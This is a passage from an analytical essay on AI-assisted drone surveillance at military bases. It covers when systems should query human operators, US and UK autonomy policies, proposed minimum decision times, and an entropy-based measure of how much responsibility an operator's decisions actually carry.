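The question must also go to someone who can answer it. An air-defence operator who sees only two blurred dots can add little, but the returning drone's pilot knows where it is. Asking the pilot "Which of these two is yours?" would resolve both tracks. A drone detected five kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds, which is enough time for this exchange if the message goes straight to the pilot.

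Finally, the answer has to lead to useful action. Even a base that can't shoot a drone down could sound an alarm and get people into shelters.

### The duty to stop or ask

Among military rules, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closest to requiring systems to query their operators. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon system must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

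The directive requires a system to stop or ask when it is about to exceed its limits. Unlike with a surveillance query, being unsure what an object is doesn't necessarily trigger this, though a commander could make it do so by setting a limit such as "engage only objects with at least a 95% chance of being a drone". The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover a base system that only watches and alerts guards.

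The rule becomes relevant if the surveillance system supplies data to a weapon. If the operator didn't answer a query about track 45, and a gun could then fire on it because of its default label, "drone", the default would have replaced the operator's input. Designers should therefore not let an unconfirmed label count as permission to fire.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Its general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) still quotes. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI weapons from choosing and attacking people without real human control.

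In June 2026, a US Senate committee added to its defence bill a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Committee approval does not make the requirement law, and the phrase does not specify what a person must know or do before a decision counts as theirs.

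A 2022 British policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, ruled out systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence followed it with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across defence, including to surveillance software. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. A project team could meet these requirements with a system that asks its operators many questions or none, provided the team could justify the choice.

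### Can people check fast enough?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). They evidently spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

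Some critics would restrict the technology until there are rules for it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) instead proposes giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that they don't simply approve whatever appears.

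Volunteers in Deza and colleagues' experiment took two or three seconds to search an image for a person, so five seconds is enough for some judgements, but it is too short to call a pilot or compare a track with the flight schedule. The proposal would also let commanders waive the limit and would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could include many of the weapons that protect bases from drones.

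The case for speed is strongest in those systems. The British guidance on SAPIENT says that the need for a rapid response "precludes manual analysis", and a defence that waits for a person may lose to a swarm. Queries partly solve this problem, because the system can handle clear cases at machine speed and save the operator's time for doubtful ones. They can't help when every object is doubtful and they all arrive at once.

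### Does a human answer make a human responsible?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, researchers at Tel Aviv University, developed a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with automation. Their measure compares two amounts of entropy:

responsibility = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as an alert or no alert, and A is everything the automation contributed. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the automation's contribution is known, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The person's share is zero if the automation's output is enough to predict the outcome, and 100% if it doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

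Suppose a system recommends an alert for half of all objects, and the operator makes the final decision every time.

| How often the operator overrules the system | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 5% of the time | 29% |
| Half the time, regardless of the recommendation | 100% |

The operator has formal authority over every decision in the table, including those in the top row. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments, people classified objects with help from systems of varying quality, and the measure predicted fairly well how much the people contributed. When the system had much better information than the person, it was usually best to follow the system, so a sensible person's share was small. People who were poor at the task tended to overrule a superior system too often, which increased their share and made the results worse.

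Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful contribution. This is a serious objection to rules that require only human approval. A minimum decision time has the same weakness, because an operator who waits five seconds and always agrees still contributes nothing to the decision.

A well-chosen query gives the operator a larger share. For objects like track 43, the operator's answer decides whether the system raises the alert, so the operator's share is 100%. The share is zero for an object with a 50% chance of being a drone, because the system would raise the alert after either answer.

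But the operator's share of the evening's decisions can be small. If the system handles 1,000 objects, asks the operator about 50 of them that are like track 43, and raises alerts about 95 of the others by itself, the operator's share across all 1,000 is about 6%. Citing the 50 answers as proof that a person controlled the other 950 decisions would be misleading.

A good counterargument is that responsibility doesn't have to match causal influence. Armed forces routinely hold commanders responsible for the actions of subordinates they didn't direct in detail. A commander who chose the system, set the penalty for missing a drone and decided when the system could act alone can reasonably be held responsible for the results, even if their share of the influence on a particular decision was zero. The measure also counts influence regardless of its quality, so an operator who decided by tossing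 a coin would score 100%.

Both arguments make it hard to justify blaming the operator alone. An operator who had seconds to judge a blurred picture may have had little real influence, while the people who set the thresholds had a great deal. Holding the right people to account depends on records of who decided what. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the US military was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. SAPIENT is designed to store every message in a database, so a query sent through it would leave a record of the question and the answer. Designers could also record the picture, the type probabilities at the time and whether the answer changed the decision.
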